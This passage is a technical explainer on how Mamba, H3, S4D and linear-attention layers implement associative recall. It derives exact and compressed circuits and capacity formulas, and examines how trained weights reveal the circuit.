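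The useful half of the state is a table with one column for each possible key and one row for each possible answer. Every step adds a 1 to one cell. In the example, the final table maps A to 6, B to 3 and C to 7. It also maps 6 to B, 3 to C and 7 to B, because the circuit doesn't distinguish keys from values. These extra entries don't affect the answer as long as no digit is used as a query.

The table also makes the circuit's state too large for a realistic vocabulary. The state holds 12 × 6 = 72 numbers for the six tokens of the example, but a single layer would need 134 million for a vocabulary of 8,192. Koren and colleagues call the design impractical and use it as a step towards a compressed version.

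### Why one layer is enough

The classic induction head needs one attention layer to copy the key to the value's position and another to match it to the query. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that a single transformer layer cannot do this, and examines whether a slight change to attention could overcome that limit.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) sketches a two-layer attention circuit that corresponds to the Mamba circuit. In the first layer, each position uses position codes to attend to the one before it and copies that token into half of its own vector, while the other half keeps the current token. A Mamba block gets the same pair, $(x_{t-1}; x_t)$, from a convolution with two weights per channel. The second attention layer takes its queries and values from the current-token half and its keys from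 the previous-token half. Its output is the sum of all tokens whose predecessor matches the current one, which is the formula derived above.

So the saving comes from the convolution, not the recurrence. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, note that their recall circuit for Mamba-2 resembles one that Li and colleagues had worked out for transformers with added convolutions. The saving also depends partly on what counts as "one layer", since a Mamba block contains two operations that move information between positions and an attention layer contains one.

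The convolution is unnecessary if the input already pairs neighbouring tokens, as it does in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023). One layer of linear attention then solves recall, provided the keys are one-hot and do not repeat. But a trained model may not use this exact circuit. The gated recurrent network trained on this task in the paper learned a different solution, with far fewer recurrent neurons than the linear-attention one.

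### H3: a layer built around the shift

Fu and colleagues arrived at a similar circuit a year before Mamba. They had found that existing state-space models did badly on small recall tasks and blamed two missing abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. For heads of size one, it computes

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

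where Q, K and V are linear projections of the input. The inner state-space layer has a shift matrix in place of the decay. At each step it moves every number in its state down by one place, so the state is a list of the most recent inputs, and the read vector (0, 1) returns the previous one. The layer multiplies this delayed key by the current value. The outer state-space layer adds up the products, and the multiplication by Q picks out the right one at query time. Written out without decay, the output is $q_t \sum_{\tau \le t} k_{\tau-1} v_\tau$.

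Fu and colleagues give the weights for a toy language with four keys and four values, in which each key has its own head. In the head for B, a value enters the outer layer only if the previous token was B, and leaves it only if the current token is B. The model carries values as two-digit binary codes, which a nonlinearity decodes at the end.

The two state-space layers in H3 have fixed coefficients, and all dependence on the input comes from the multiplications between them. In Mamba, the write and read vectors depend on the input and serve the same purpose as those multiplications.

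Results from trained two-layer models supported the design, though only on a very small task. On associative recall with ten tokens and sequences of length 20, H3 reached 99.8% accuracy and attention reached 100%. S4D, a simplified version of S4, reached 86.0%. Guessing gives 25% on this task.

### Three circuits for Mamba-2, Mamba and S4D

Huang and colleagues wrote down exact solutions to MQAR for three kinds of layer. In their version of the task, a sequence lists κ key-value pairs, the keys come from a set of κ keys, and all padding consists of values.

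Mamba-2 has the simplest circuit. It runs separate convolutions for its input, write vector and read vector, so Huang and colleagues shift only the write vector by one token and need no duplication. They also restrict the write and read vectors to the keys, so nothing enters the state when the previous token is a value. The sum is otherwise the same as Koren and colleagues'.

Mamba-1 has one convolution for everything. Koren and colleagues deal with this by duplicating the input, whereas Huang and colleagues let key and value mix and use a nonlinearity to sort them out. A key enters as twice its one-hot vector and a value as its one-hot vector. The convolution then computes

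$$\hat{x}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{t-1} + 2x_t - 1)$$

number by number. A key followed by a value leaves 1 for each of them. A value followed by a key leaves 0 for the value and 3 for the key, so no key gets tied to the value before it. The write vector and the read vector are both the key part of $\hat{x}_t$.

For A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the vector at position 3 contains one unit of B and one unit of the digit 3, while the vectors at positions 2 and 6 each contain only three units of B. The last row of the implicit attention matrix is therefore (0, 0, 9, 3, 0, 0, 9). Its largest weights are on the two B's, as in the broken circuit without the shift, so someone who looked at the row alone would conclude that the layer retrieves the key. The answer is still correct because the layer's output contains 57 units of B and 3 units of the digit 3, and the final output layer scores only values, so 3 is the only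 value with a score above zero.

The one awkward case is when two keys are adjacent among the queries. The read vector then contains both, but the current key outweighs the previous one by 3 to 1, so the correct value still scores highest.

With S4D in place of Mamba's selective layer, the write and read vectors cannot depend on the input. Huang and colleagues reserve a block of channels for each key, with one channel per possible value. A convolution with a high threshold lets a signal through only when a key precedes a value, and it places a 1 in that value's channel within the key's block. The S4D layer sums these signals. When a key appears as a query, the gate zeroes every other key's block. Every coefficient in the S4D layer is 1, so the implicit attention matrix has ones everywhere on and below the diagonal for any input, and all the matching happens in the gate, outside the matrix.

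| Circuit | Where key and value meet | Where query meets key | Last row for A 6 B 3 C 7 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues' exact circuit | Duplication and convolution | Read and write vectors | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| H3, head for B | Shift layer and multiplication | Multiplication by Q | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Mamba-2 | Convolution on the write vector | Read and write vectors | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Mamba-1 | Convolution with ReLU | Read and write vectors | 0 0 9 3 0 0 9 |
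| S4D in a Mamba block | Convolution with ReLU | Gate | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The H3 row combines the outer layer with the multiplications around it. All five circuits output 3. A row with a single bright entry at the value is good evidence of this type of recall circuit, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model can't recall or that it uses a different layer for recall.

The circuits also differ in the size and layout of their memory. For 16 keys and 128 values, the uncompressed Mamba solutions need a width of 144 and a state size of 16, so they hold 2,304 numbers. The S4D solution holds 2,048 numbers in one column, so its embedding must be 2,048 wide. Koren and colleagues' circuit would hold 41,472 numbers for the same 144 tokens, because it gives every token a column and stores both halves of each pair.

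Huang and colleagues then compressed their solutions and compared the resulting sizes with those of trained models, taking the best of seven training runs. The predicted sizes were reasonably good at separating models that reached 100% from those that fell short. This supports the size predictions more than the circuits themselves, and Huang and colleagues do not rule out other solutions.

### Separators, decay and repeated keys

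Real text rarely puts a value right after its key. In "A = 6", the circuit would answer a query for A with the equals sign. A convolution that reaches back two tokens fixes this, and Mamba's default window can reach back three. But the filter is the same at every position, so it cannot handle text where the gap varies. A filter that combined the previous two tokens would return the equals sign and the 6 with equal weight. Keys that span several tokens cause a similar problem, because a two-token window links the value only to the last piece of the key.

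The exact circuit can tolerate a lot of decay. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the entry for the digit 3 in the example falls from 1 to 0.9³ = 0.729, but it is still the largest because the rest of the row is zero. Even after 100 steps, a weight of about 0.00003 would be enough. This depends on the vectors being one-hot, because any noise in the scores would hide a weight that small. Huang and colleagues avoid the issue by setting the decay rate to zero.

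The circuit depends most heavily on each key having occurred only once before the query. In the sequence A 6 B 3 B 8 B, the value of B changes from 3 to 8. The last row is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), so the layer returns 3 and 8 with equal scores. In the toy language of Fu and colleagues, a repeated key always has the same value, so repetition only increases the correct answer's score.

Queries can cause the same problem. If padding follows a query, as in A 6 B 3 C 7 B 2, the layer stores 2 under B, and another query for B would return both 3 and 2. MQAR asks for each key only once, but a key can also appear in the random padding before its query. Koren and colleagues' proof of perfect recall covers only the listed pairs, so strictly it holds only when the padding contains no such repeats. They are rare when the vocabulary is large.

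To test repeated keys, Koren and colleagues trained linear models on sequences in which each key appears $N_k$ times with different values, and the last value is the correct answer. As expected from the sum, one-layer models scored about $1/N_k$, no better than guessing among the values stored for that key.

The models in this test had no decay, but adding a decay factor of 0.9 would break the tie. In A 6 B 3 B 8 B, the final B would return 3 with a weight of 0.729 and 8 with a weight of 0.9, favoring the later value. This is unreliable, because repeated old entries can outweigh a new one. If the text had assigned 3 to B twice before changing it to 8, the two old entries would have a combined weight of about 1.3, more than the new entry's 0.9. A stronger decay would prevent that, but it would also fade every other pair in the state.

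A better remedy erases only the outdated entry, as DeltaNet's update rule does. Mamba-1 cannot do this in the exact circuit, because each channel has one step size for its whole state, and a large step erases the entries for all keys. Huang and colleagues propose a variant in which the step size varies along the state instead of across the channels. Each key's column then has its own step size, so the layer can clear B's column without changing those for A and C. They prove that one such layer can return the token that followed the latest occurrence of any token, with a state size of V and a width of 2V. In training, the variant matched or outperformed ordinary Mamba at every size they tried.

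Adding a second layer also resolved the problem in Koren and colleagues' test. They held the total state size constant, so the gain did not come from extra memory. They explain that the first layer can read back the value currently stored for the key, and the second can then write the difference between the new value and the old one. Their evidence for this mechanism is the gain in accuracy, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

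## How does the circuit work when the state is smaller than the vocabulary?

The exact circuit gives every token its own direction at right angles to all the others, so the embedding width D and the state size N both have to equal the vocabulary size V. A layer with N = 16 has room for only 16 such directions. With more than 16 tokens, some write vectors must overlap, and each lookup then also returns a little of what the layer stored under other keys.

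For example, when N = 2, three keys of length one could be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). After the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7, a query for B gives the values 6, 3 and 7 weights of 0, 1 and 0.8. The correct digit, 3, still has the highest score, but 7 also contributes to the output. If A and B both had the value 3, a query for C would return 3 instead of 7, because the weights 0.6 and 0.8 would add up to a score of 1.4 for 3, against 1 for 7.

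Compressing the values causes a second leak. Suppose the digits 6, 3 and 7 have the same three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The query for B then reads

$$1 \times (0, 1) + 0.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 1.64)$$

from the state. The dot products of this result with the three digit vectors are 0.48, 1.64 and 1.60. The correct digit wins by 0.04, whereas in the exact circuit it would win by 1.

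### How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit

Two dimensions are an extreme case, and the crowding eases quickly as dimensions are added. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a mathematical result from 1984, says that a linear map can squeeze any n vectors of length one into far fewer dimensions while changing each of their dot products by at most a chosen tolerance ε. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of n, divided by ε². For one-hot vectors, Koren and colleagues use the formula

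$$d = \frac{4 \ln V}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A vocabulary of 8,192 with a tolerance of 0.1 needs about 3,600 dimensions. Doubling the vocabulary adds fewer than 300 dimensions, but halving the tolerance quadruples the total.

The proof uses a random matrix whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d. Multiplying a vector by this matrix usually hardly changes the vector's length, and the chance of a large change shrinks exponentially with d. Dot products also hardly change, because they can be computed from the lengths of sums and differences of vectors. There are only about n² pairs of vectors, so when d is large enough, the chance that at least one pair's dot product changes too much is below 1. At least one matrix must therefore work for every pair.

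The lemma bounds the overlap of the worst pair, and most pairs overlap much less. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√64 = 0.125, with either sign equally likely. For 1,024 tokens in 64 dimensions, the formula guarantees only that no overlap exceeds 0.66.

### Two compressions and two errors

Koren and colleagues build the compressed circuit by changing two parts of the exact one. Their embedding matrix E turns each token into D numbers instead of V, and a second matrix F shortens keys and queries from D numbers to N. The write vector becomes $B_t = F E x_{t-1}$ and the read vector $C_t = F E x_t$, and $E^\top$ decodes the retrieved value at the end. The other steps stay the same. With $\tilde{E} = FE$, the output is

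$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} (E^\top E\, x_\tau)\,\langle \tilde{E} x_{\tau-1},\, \tilde{E} x_t \rangle$$

In the exact circuit, the dot product was 1 for a matching key and 0 otherwise, and $E^\top E$ left the value unchanged. Here both hold only approximately. The key-matching error is of size $\varepsilon_k$, which shrinks as N grows, and the value-decoding error is of size $\varepsilon_v$, which shrinks as D grows.

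The implicit attention matrix contains only the first error. Its entries are the dot products between write and read vectors, so with random directions and N = 16, a typical wrong entry has a magnitude of about 0.25, while the correct entry is near 1. Decoding by $E^\top$ happens after the matrix is applied, so a layer with a large N and a very small D could have a clean matrix, with one large entry at the right value, and still produce the wrong token.

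Decay makes the noise more harmful because it shrinks the correct entry. With a decay factor of 0.9, that entry falls to 0.12 after 20 steps, which is below the typical noise from a recent pair at N = 16. The exact circuit would still answer correctly in this case. Koren and colleagues' theory assumes no decay.

When the query matches one fact, each of the other facts leaves a residue equal to the product of the two errors, $\varepsilon_k \varepsilon_v$. If all the residues raise the score of the same wrong token, their sum grows in proportion to the number of facts, $N_f$. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows as $\sqrt{N_f}$. For example, 100 residues of size 0.01 can add up to 1 at worst, which equals the correct score, but their typical sum is 0.1.

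This difference determines how much memory the circuit needs. ND has to grow with the square of $N_f \ln V$ in the worst case, but only with $N_f \ln V$ itself for recall with high probability.

Small states are practical because of the circuit's average-case behavior. The worst-case guarantee can require a larger state than the exact circuit when the vocabulary is small. For a single query, the guarantee requires $\varepsilon_v + \varepsilon_k + 2N_f\,\varepsilon_v\varepsilon_k < 1/2$. With V = 1,024, 16 facts and equal errors, this gives D and N of about 2,900 each, nearly three times what the exact circuit needs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the same 16 facts need D and N of about 4,500 each, so the guarantee does save memory.

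### The state as a hash table

A hash table is a data structure that runs each key through a function, the hash, and uses the resulting short code to decide where to store the value. Koren and colleagues read the compressed state in this way. $\tilde{E}$ is the hash function, and storing a fact means adding the encoded value times the hashed key to the state. A lookup hashes the query, compares it with the stored keys through dot products, and decodes the result. In both cases, the stored contents look meaningless without the hash function. (Koren and colleagues also decoded the states of trained models to test this reading.)

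The hash table comparison fits the order of operations better than the storage. An ordinary hash table puts each pair in one slot and can detect a collision by comparing the stored key with the query. In the recurrent layer, each write changes all D × N numbers, and every stored pair contributes to every lookup. Collisions go undetected and add noise to the scores. An ordinary table can also report that a key is missing, whereas this circuit returns whichever token gets the highest score from the noise.

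The hash function also differs because it is a linear map, which preserves similarity. Keys with similar embeddings get similar codes and are easier to confuse, whereas many hash functions scatter similar keys as widely as possible. Koren and colleagues therefore compare the circuit to similarity-preserving hashing, a family of methods for finding approximate matches.

This circuit uses distributed storage, while the one by Huang and colleagues compresses the values but keeps a separate column for each key. That design needs N to equal the number of keys. Koren and colleagues report a one-layer Mamba that solved a task with 512 possible keys perfectly at N = 32 and D = 64, so it cannot have stored each key in a separate column.

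### A formula for recall

To predict how often the circuit succeeds, Koren and colleagues treat the scores as random numbers. The score of the correct value centers on 1, the scores of all other tokens center on 0, and all have roughly the same variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{aN_f + N}{ND} = \frac{aN_f}{ND} + \frac{1}{D}$$

The first term is the noise from other facts, each of which contributes the product of a key overlap (variance 1/N) and a value overlap (variance 1/D). The second term arises because the retrieved value's vector overlaps with those of other tokens. It would remain even if the keys matched perfectly.

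The correct score has to beat the largest of about V wrong ones. The largest of V normal random numbers is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above their mean, so the probability of success is

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2.33) is 99%. For a trained linear model with a single query (AR), a = 1.

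With V = 1,024, the second root is 3.72. Reaching 99% therefore requires the first root to be 3.72 + 2.33 = 6.05, so ND/($N_f$ + N) must be 36.6. For 16 facts:

| State size N | Width D for 99% recall | D × N |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 73 | about 1,170 |
| 64 | about 46 | about 2,930 |

The exact circuit has D × N = 1,048,576 for this vocabulary. At N = 16, a width of 28 already gives 50% recall, so the formula predicts that recall improves gradually instead of jumping. D cannot fall below about 37 however large N becomes, because the 1/D term remains.

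These figures are rough. The width of 46 at N = 64 is slightly too low, because keys computed from 46 numbers can use at most 46 of the 64 dimensions. Allowing for that gives about 49. Using √(2 ln V) has the opposite effect, making the estimated widths too high, because it overstates the largest wrong score at this vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also give a finer approximation of that score, 3.12 instead of 3.72, which would lower the required width at N = 16 from 73 to about 59.

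The constant a is the number of stored pairs that add noise, divided by the number of facts. With randomly chosen weights, a = 2 for AR, because the circuit also stores the useless pairs between facts, such as 6 followed by B. A trained model can halve a by keeping keys and values in separate subspaces, so that a query for a key gets no noise from those pairs. In MQAR, a is about 5/4, because about a quarter of the adjacent pairs in the query section look like new facts. This raises the required width at N = 16 from 73 to 82.

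By the formula, the model can recall more facts than its state has dimensions. With a state size of N = 16, 64 facts would need a width of about 183 for 99% recall. The state limits the implicit attention matrix to rank 16, so the matrix cannot match each of the 64 queries exactly. Approximate matches are enough for the right token to score highest.

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) uses a stricter criterion. It compares the signal in the retrieved vector with the noise and concludes that the key dimension should be at least about as large as the number of pairs. With 16 facts and N = 16, the noise is as strong as the signal, yet the formula predicts 99% recall at D = 73. Recall can succeed despite the noise because the decoder only has to find the token whose embedding best fits the retrieved vector.

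Related work on linear memories stored in a model's weights supports the form of Koren and colleagues' formula. When the facts far outnumber N, the formula's 50% point is at $N_f \ln V / (ND) = 1/2$. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the threshold $p \ln p / d^2 = 1/2$ for storing p associations in a d × d matrix. The two thresholds match if $N_f$ = V = p and N = D = d. The problems differ, though, because training can adjust the whole matrix to all p associations at once, while a recurrent layer adds them one by one. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the logarithm to the same cause, a maximum over many competing outputs, and finds that capacity depends strongly on what counts as successful retrieval.

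### How small could any state be?

A cleverer circuit might need less memory, but there is a limit for all of them. Suppose the state consists of S numbers with b bits each, so that it can distinguish at most $2^{bS}$ different contexts. Half of the vocabulary serves as values, so the answers to all possible queries contain $N_f \log_2(V/2)$ bits. Since any key may be queried later, the state has to retain almost all of this information. For an error rate of δ, Koren and colleagues derive

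$$bS \ge (1-\delta)\,N_f \log_2(V/2) - 1$$

The bound does not depend on the update rule, so it also holds for the full nonlinear Mamba. It grows with $N_f \log V$, as does the memory of the compressed circuit, but the circuit uses far more memory than the bound requires. For V = 1,024, 16 facts and 99% recall, the bound is about 142 bits, or nine numbers at 16 bits each. The compressed circuit needs a width of 73 at N = 16 and stores both halves of each pair, so its state holds 2 × 73 × 16 = 2,336 numbers. The bound therefore rules out circuits that scale better than this one, but not circuits that scale the same way with a much smaller constant.

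Earlier lower bounds on state size did not depend on vocabulary size. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves that the number of bits in the state must grow at least in proportion to the input length. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives an explicit constant for MQAR: a state of m numbers with p bits each must satisfy mp ≥ T/2 for an input of T tokens.

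Both use an argument in which Alice and Bob each hold part of a problem. Alice runs the model on the key-value pairs and sends only the final state to Bob, who then runs the queries. If the model always answers correctly, they can solve a problem known to require sending a certain number of bits, so the state must contain at least that many. The MQAR version gives a bound of one bit per pair. Koren and colleagues instead count the full information in each value, which is nine bits for a vocabulary of 1,024.

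### Testing the formula on trained models

Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models over grids of widths and state sizes, typically with 500 to 1,000 grid points per experiment. In the linear models, a larger D could make up for a smaller N and vice versa, as the formula predicts. The accuracies fell close to one curve for AR, and for MQAR with a = 5/4, when plotted against √(ND/($aN_f$ + N)).

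Koren and colleagues trained each grid point with three to five random seeds and reported the best result. This suits a question about capacity, which depends on whether a solution exists rather than how often training finds it, but it makes the grids overstate what a single training run would achieve. In the one grid they break down by seed, the boundary between success and failure stayed in much the same place, and the seeds differed mainly in isolated failures to learn.

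A larger test used a linear model with D = 150 and N = 75, vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 50,000, and contexts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, with one fact for every four tokens. Koren and colleagues applied the inverse of Φ to each accuracy. Under the formula, the results should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1 (ignoring the sign) when plotted against the size of the largest wrong score. The fitted slopes ranged from 1.18 to 1.56. Koren and colleagues attribute the difference from 1 to the approximations in the formula.

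All of these slopes are steeper than the formula predicts, though, so recall falls faster as the vocabulary grows. Between vocabularies of 1,000 and 50,000, the largest wrong score rises by about one standard deviation, so the formula predicts that a model with 95% recall would fall to about 74%. With a slope of 1.56, it would fall to about 53%. The logarithmic form looks roughly right, but the formula overestimates recall when extrapolated from small vocabularies to those of language models.

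The full Mamba block, with its gate, nonlinearities and step sizes, did better than the linear model. Its accuracies fit the same curve if a is halved, from 5/4 to 5/8 for MQAR. In the example with V = 1,024 and 16 facts, halving a would lower the required width at N = 16 from 82 to about 59.

Koren and colleagues chose the factor of one half to fit the data rather than deriving it, so the fit is not an independent prediction of how much the full model can recall. Still, the same value works for several vocabulary sizes and numbers of facts, which suggests that N and D limit the full model in much the same way as the linear one. This doesn't show that the full model uses the same circuit. The lower bound means that every recurrent model needs more memory as $N_f \log V$ grows, so a different circuit that used its memory well could produce a similar curve.

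### Adding layers and heads

Koren and colleagues predict that recall in a model with several layers depends on the number of layers times N. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the original tokens to every layer. Each layer can therefore perform its own lookup with a different matrix F, and the model adds up the results. The correct entries reinforce each other while the key-matching errors partly cancel, as they would in a single layer with a larger N. The value-decoding error remains because all layers use the same embedding.

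The experiments on simplified linear models agree closely. One layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached about 38% on the same MQAR task.

In the construction, the effective matrix is the sum of all the layers' implicit attention matrices. Each layer's matrix may have a noisy row with several bright entries, even though the sum singles out the right value.

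Heads are less straightforward. As in attention, the heads of a Mamba-2 layer can have their own inputs, write vectors and read vectors or share some of them. Koren and colleagues compare four patterns with a single-head layer of the same D and N:

| Pattern | What each head has of its own | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-value (Mamba-2's default) | Inputs | Same as one head |
| Multi-query | Read vectors | Same or worse |
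| Multi-key | Write vectors | Same or worse |
| Multi-head | All three | Same or better |

In the multi-value pattern, the heads share the same keys and queries, and each handles one piece of the value vector. The layer then rejoins the pieces. In the multi-query and multi-key patterns, all heads share one compressed input with only D divided by the number of heads dimensions, so decoding is noisier. Separate read vectors don't compensate for this because they all have to match the same write vectors.

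In the trained models, only the multi-head pattern improved recall. Koren and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger effective state, up to N times the number of heads. They derive this limit by assuming that each head stores the full value vector, but in the layer they define, each head stores only its own share, so the state holds the same number of values as with one head. The measured improvement must therefore come from better use of the same memory, though the multi-head pattern also has more trainable weights.

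### Other measurements of capacity

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found a similar relationship in linear attention. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, they trained models with states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers on MQAR. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With a vocabulary of 32,768, plain linear attention needed 36 numbers per pair, an increase of 12.5%. The logarithm of the vocabulary size rises by 15%, so the result is close to the increase expected from Koren and colleagues' formula.

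Lindqvist and Orvieto also held the state size constant while varying the model's width, number of parameters and head layout. Most configurations stayed near the same line. The main exceptions were some narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided layouts with few heads. The narrow models may have deviated because of the noise term 1/D, which a larger state cannot remove. Unlike Koren and colleagues, Lindqvist and Orvieto averaged over seeds, so the pattern does not depend on picking the best run.

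They then used the ratio of 36 to predict that one layer at the size they use in language models could store roughly 3,600 pairs. In a context of 16,000 tokens with 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and linear attention 3,018. This is strong evidence that the scaling continues well beyond toy sizes, at least after training specifically on the task.

Copying appears to follow a similar rule. Jelassi and colleagues linked poor copying to the fixed-size state in 2024. Lindqvist and Orvieto adapted their task, in which a model reads a sequence of random tokens and then reproduces it, and the amount recalled again grew with the size of the state. The task has no explicit keys, so the result concerns storage more generally and does not test the recall circuit.

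*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) isolates the effect of state size further by comparing two-layer models without convolutions, decay or nonlinearities. It enlarges the state up to 16-fold while adding only 8% to the non-embedding parameters. Each doubling of the state roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could store.

A large state is not always enough for good recall. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), the average recall of gated linear attention rose steadily as the state grew, and recalling more pairs required a larger state. But plain linear attention did poorly with 16 and 24 pairs at every state size in the comparison. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) found differences between recurrent designs when one layer had a state of about 1,000 numbers, but none when the state was ample, because every design solved every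 setting.

All of these tests use arbitrary pairings of tokens, which allow a model to spread its keys out evenly, but keys in real text can be similar in meaning. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) argues that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss capacity helps little here, because similar keys have similar embeddings and interference grows with the number of facts times the similarity of their keys. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) divides the retrieval error into a part that shrinks with more memory and a part that depends on how the stored vectors are arranged. Koren and colleagues' formula covers only the first part. If keys overlap by 0.3 because they mean similar things, a larger N will not reduce that overlap unless the model learns to map them to more distinct write vectors.

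## How can the circuit be found in trained weights?

The designed circuits have simple weights. The input projection, for example, is two identity matrices stacked vertically. Training the simplified linear model on MQAR will almost certainly not produce these matrices, even if the model learns exactly the designed circuit. Koren and colleagues therefore look for products of weights that are the same in every version of the circuit.

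### Many weights, one function

The embedding matrix E and the input projection $P_{\mathrm{in}}$ act one straight after the other, so the layer only ever sees their product. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Then

$$(P_{\mathrm{in}}Q)(Q^\top E) = P_{\mathrm{in}}(QQ^\top)E = P_{\mathrm{in}}E$$

Rotating all of a model's embeddings leaves every output unchanged if the next matrix rotates them back and the output projection $P_{\mathrm{out}}$ becomes $Q^\top P_{\mathrm{out}}$. The output projection has to change because decoding uses $E^\top$, which is rotated too.

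Take D = 2 with the embeddings A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). One possible rotation turns them into A = (0.6, −0.8) and B = (0.8, 0.6). Each identity matrix in the input projection becomes

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and Q times (0.6, −0.8) is (1, 0) again. With D = 64 there are infinitely many such rotations, and training has no reason to prefer the one that leaves an identity matrix behind.

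The state allows even more freedom. In a model without decay, multiplying all write vectors by an invertible matrix R and all read vectors by the transposed inverse of R leaves every dot product $B_\tau \cdot C_t$ unchanged. The numbers in the state change completely, but the output doesn't. (Mamba-1's separate decay rates would restrict this, because mixing numbers that decay at different speeds does change the output.)

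One way around the problem is to fix the input projection, the convolution and the output projection at their designed values and train only the rest. The compression matrix F, which shortens keys and queries to N numbers, can then be read from the learned weights. But this builds part of the expected circuit into the model. Koren and colleagues point out that when all the weights are trained, no single matrix contains F, because training spreads the compression across the input projection, the convolution and the matrices that produce B and C.

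### Two operators that rotations cannot change

The linear model has a convolution window of two tokens, so everything the layer knows at step t comes from the pair $\xi_t = (x_{t-1};\, x_t)$, a list of 2V numbers with a 1 for the previous token and a 1 for the current one. The layer's input is $\hat{E}\xi_t$, where

$$\hat{E} = \big(\mathrm{diag}(w_{\mathrm{prev}})\,P_{\mathrm{in}}E \;\big|\; \mathrm{diag}(w_{\mathrm{cur}})\,P_{\mathrm{in}}E\big)$$

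and $w_{\mathrm{prev}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{cur}}$ hold the two convolution weights of each channel. If $S_B$ and $S_C$ are the matrices that compute the write and read vectors from this input, the whole model reduces to

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} G_{vv}\,\xi_\tau\,\big(\xi_\tau^\top G_{kq}\,\xi_t\big), \qquad G_{kq} = (S_B\hat{E})^\top(S_C\hat{E}), \qquad G_{vv} = E^\top P_{\mathrm{out}}\hat{E}$$

The term in brackets is the entry $\alpha(t,\tau)$ of the implicit attention matrix. $G_{kq}$ therefore determines how strongly any stored pair matches any query, and $G_{vv}$ determines what a matched pair adds to the token scores. Q and R cancel out of these products. Only the scale remains arbitrary, because doubling $G_{kq}$ and halving $G_{vv}$ has no effect. This means the pattern of the entries is informative, but their absolute size is not.

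Computing the operators takes a few lines and no input text:

```
# E: (D, V)   P_in: (K, D)   P_out: (D, K)   S_B, S_C: (N, K)
# w_prev, w_cur: (K,)        K channels, here K = 2D
U    = P_in @ E
pair = hstack([w_prev[:, None] * U, w_cur[:, None] * U])   # (K, 2V)
G_kq = (S_B @ pair).T @ (S_C @ pair)                       # (2V, 2V)
G_vv = E.T @ P_out @ pair                                  # (V, 2V)
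```

Because each $\xi$ contains two tokens, $G_{kq}$ has four blocks of size V × V, one for each way of comparing a token from the stored pair with a token from the query's pair. The circuit uses only one of them:

| | Token before the query, $x_{t-1}$ | Query token, $x_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stored key position, $x_{\tau-1}$ | 0 | near identity |
| Stored value position, $x_\tau$ | 0 | 0 |

In the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the last query's pair is (7, B) and the stored fact is the pair (B, 3). The four blocks compare B with 7, B with B, 3 with 7, and 3 with B, and only the comparison of B with B should count. Large entries in the bottom right block would mean that the layer matches the query to the stored token itself, as in the broken circuit without the shift, which returns the key. $G_{vv}$ has two blocks. The circuit predicts zeros for the token at the key position and a near-identity block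 for the token at the value position. (Koren and colleagues print both predictions transposed.)

### What the trained weights look like

Koren and colleagues trained linear models on MQAR at several combinations of D and N, then computed both operators for them. The predicted blocks stood out, and the entries in all other blocks were close to zero. The models compare the query only with the token before each stored position and return only the token at that position.

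For the linear model, this resemblance between attention maps is stronger evidence than it would normally be. The formula for $y_t$ has no other terms, so $G_{kq}$ and $G_{vv}$ describe everything the model does. But the comparison relies on heat maps, so it is unclear how small the unwanted entries are. For a query at the end of a 64-token sequence, the model sums 192 entries from the three unwanted blocks. If each were 0.02, too faint to notice beside entries near 1, their total weight could reach 3.84, spread over the tokens in the context. Setting those blocks to zero and measuring recall again would show whether they affect it.

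The main block of $G_{kq}$ is "near identity" only in the sense that its diagonal entries are larger than the others. The block is a product of two matrices with N rows, so its rank is at most N, while an identity matrix of size V has rank V. With V = 1,024, N = 16 and random directions, each row has a 1 on the diagonal and 1,023 other entries with a typical size of 0.25. The squares of those other entries sum to about 64, compared with 1 for the diagonal, so the block as a whole is far from the identity. The diagonal would still look bright in a heat map, and recall depends on the size of the individual entries.

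### Why the blocks depart from the identity

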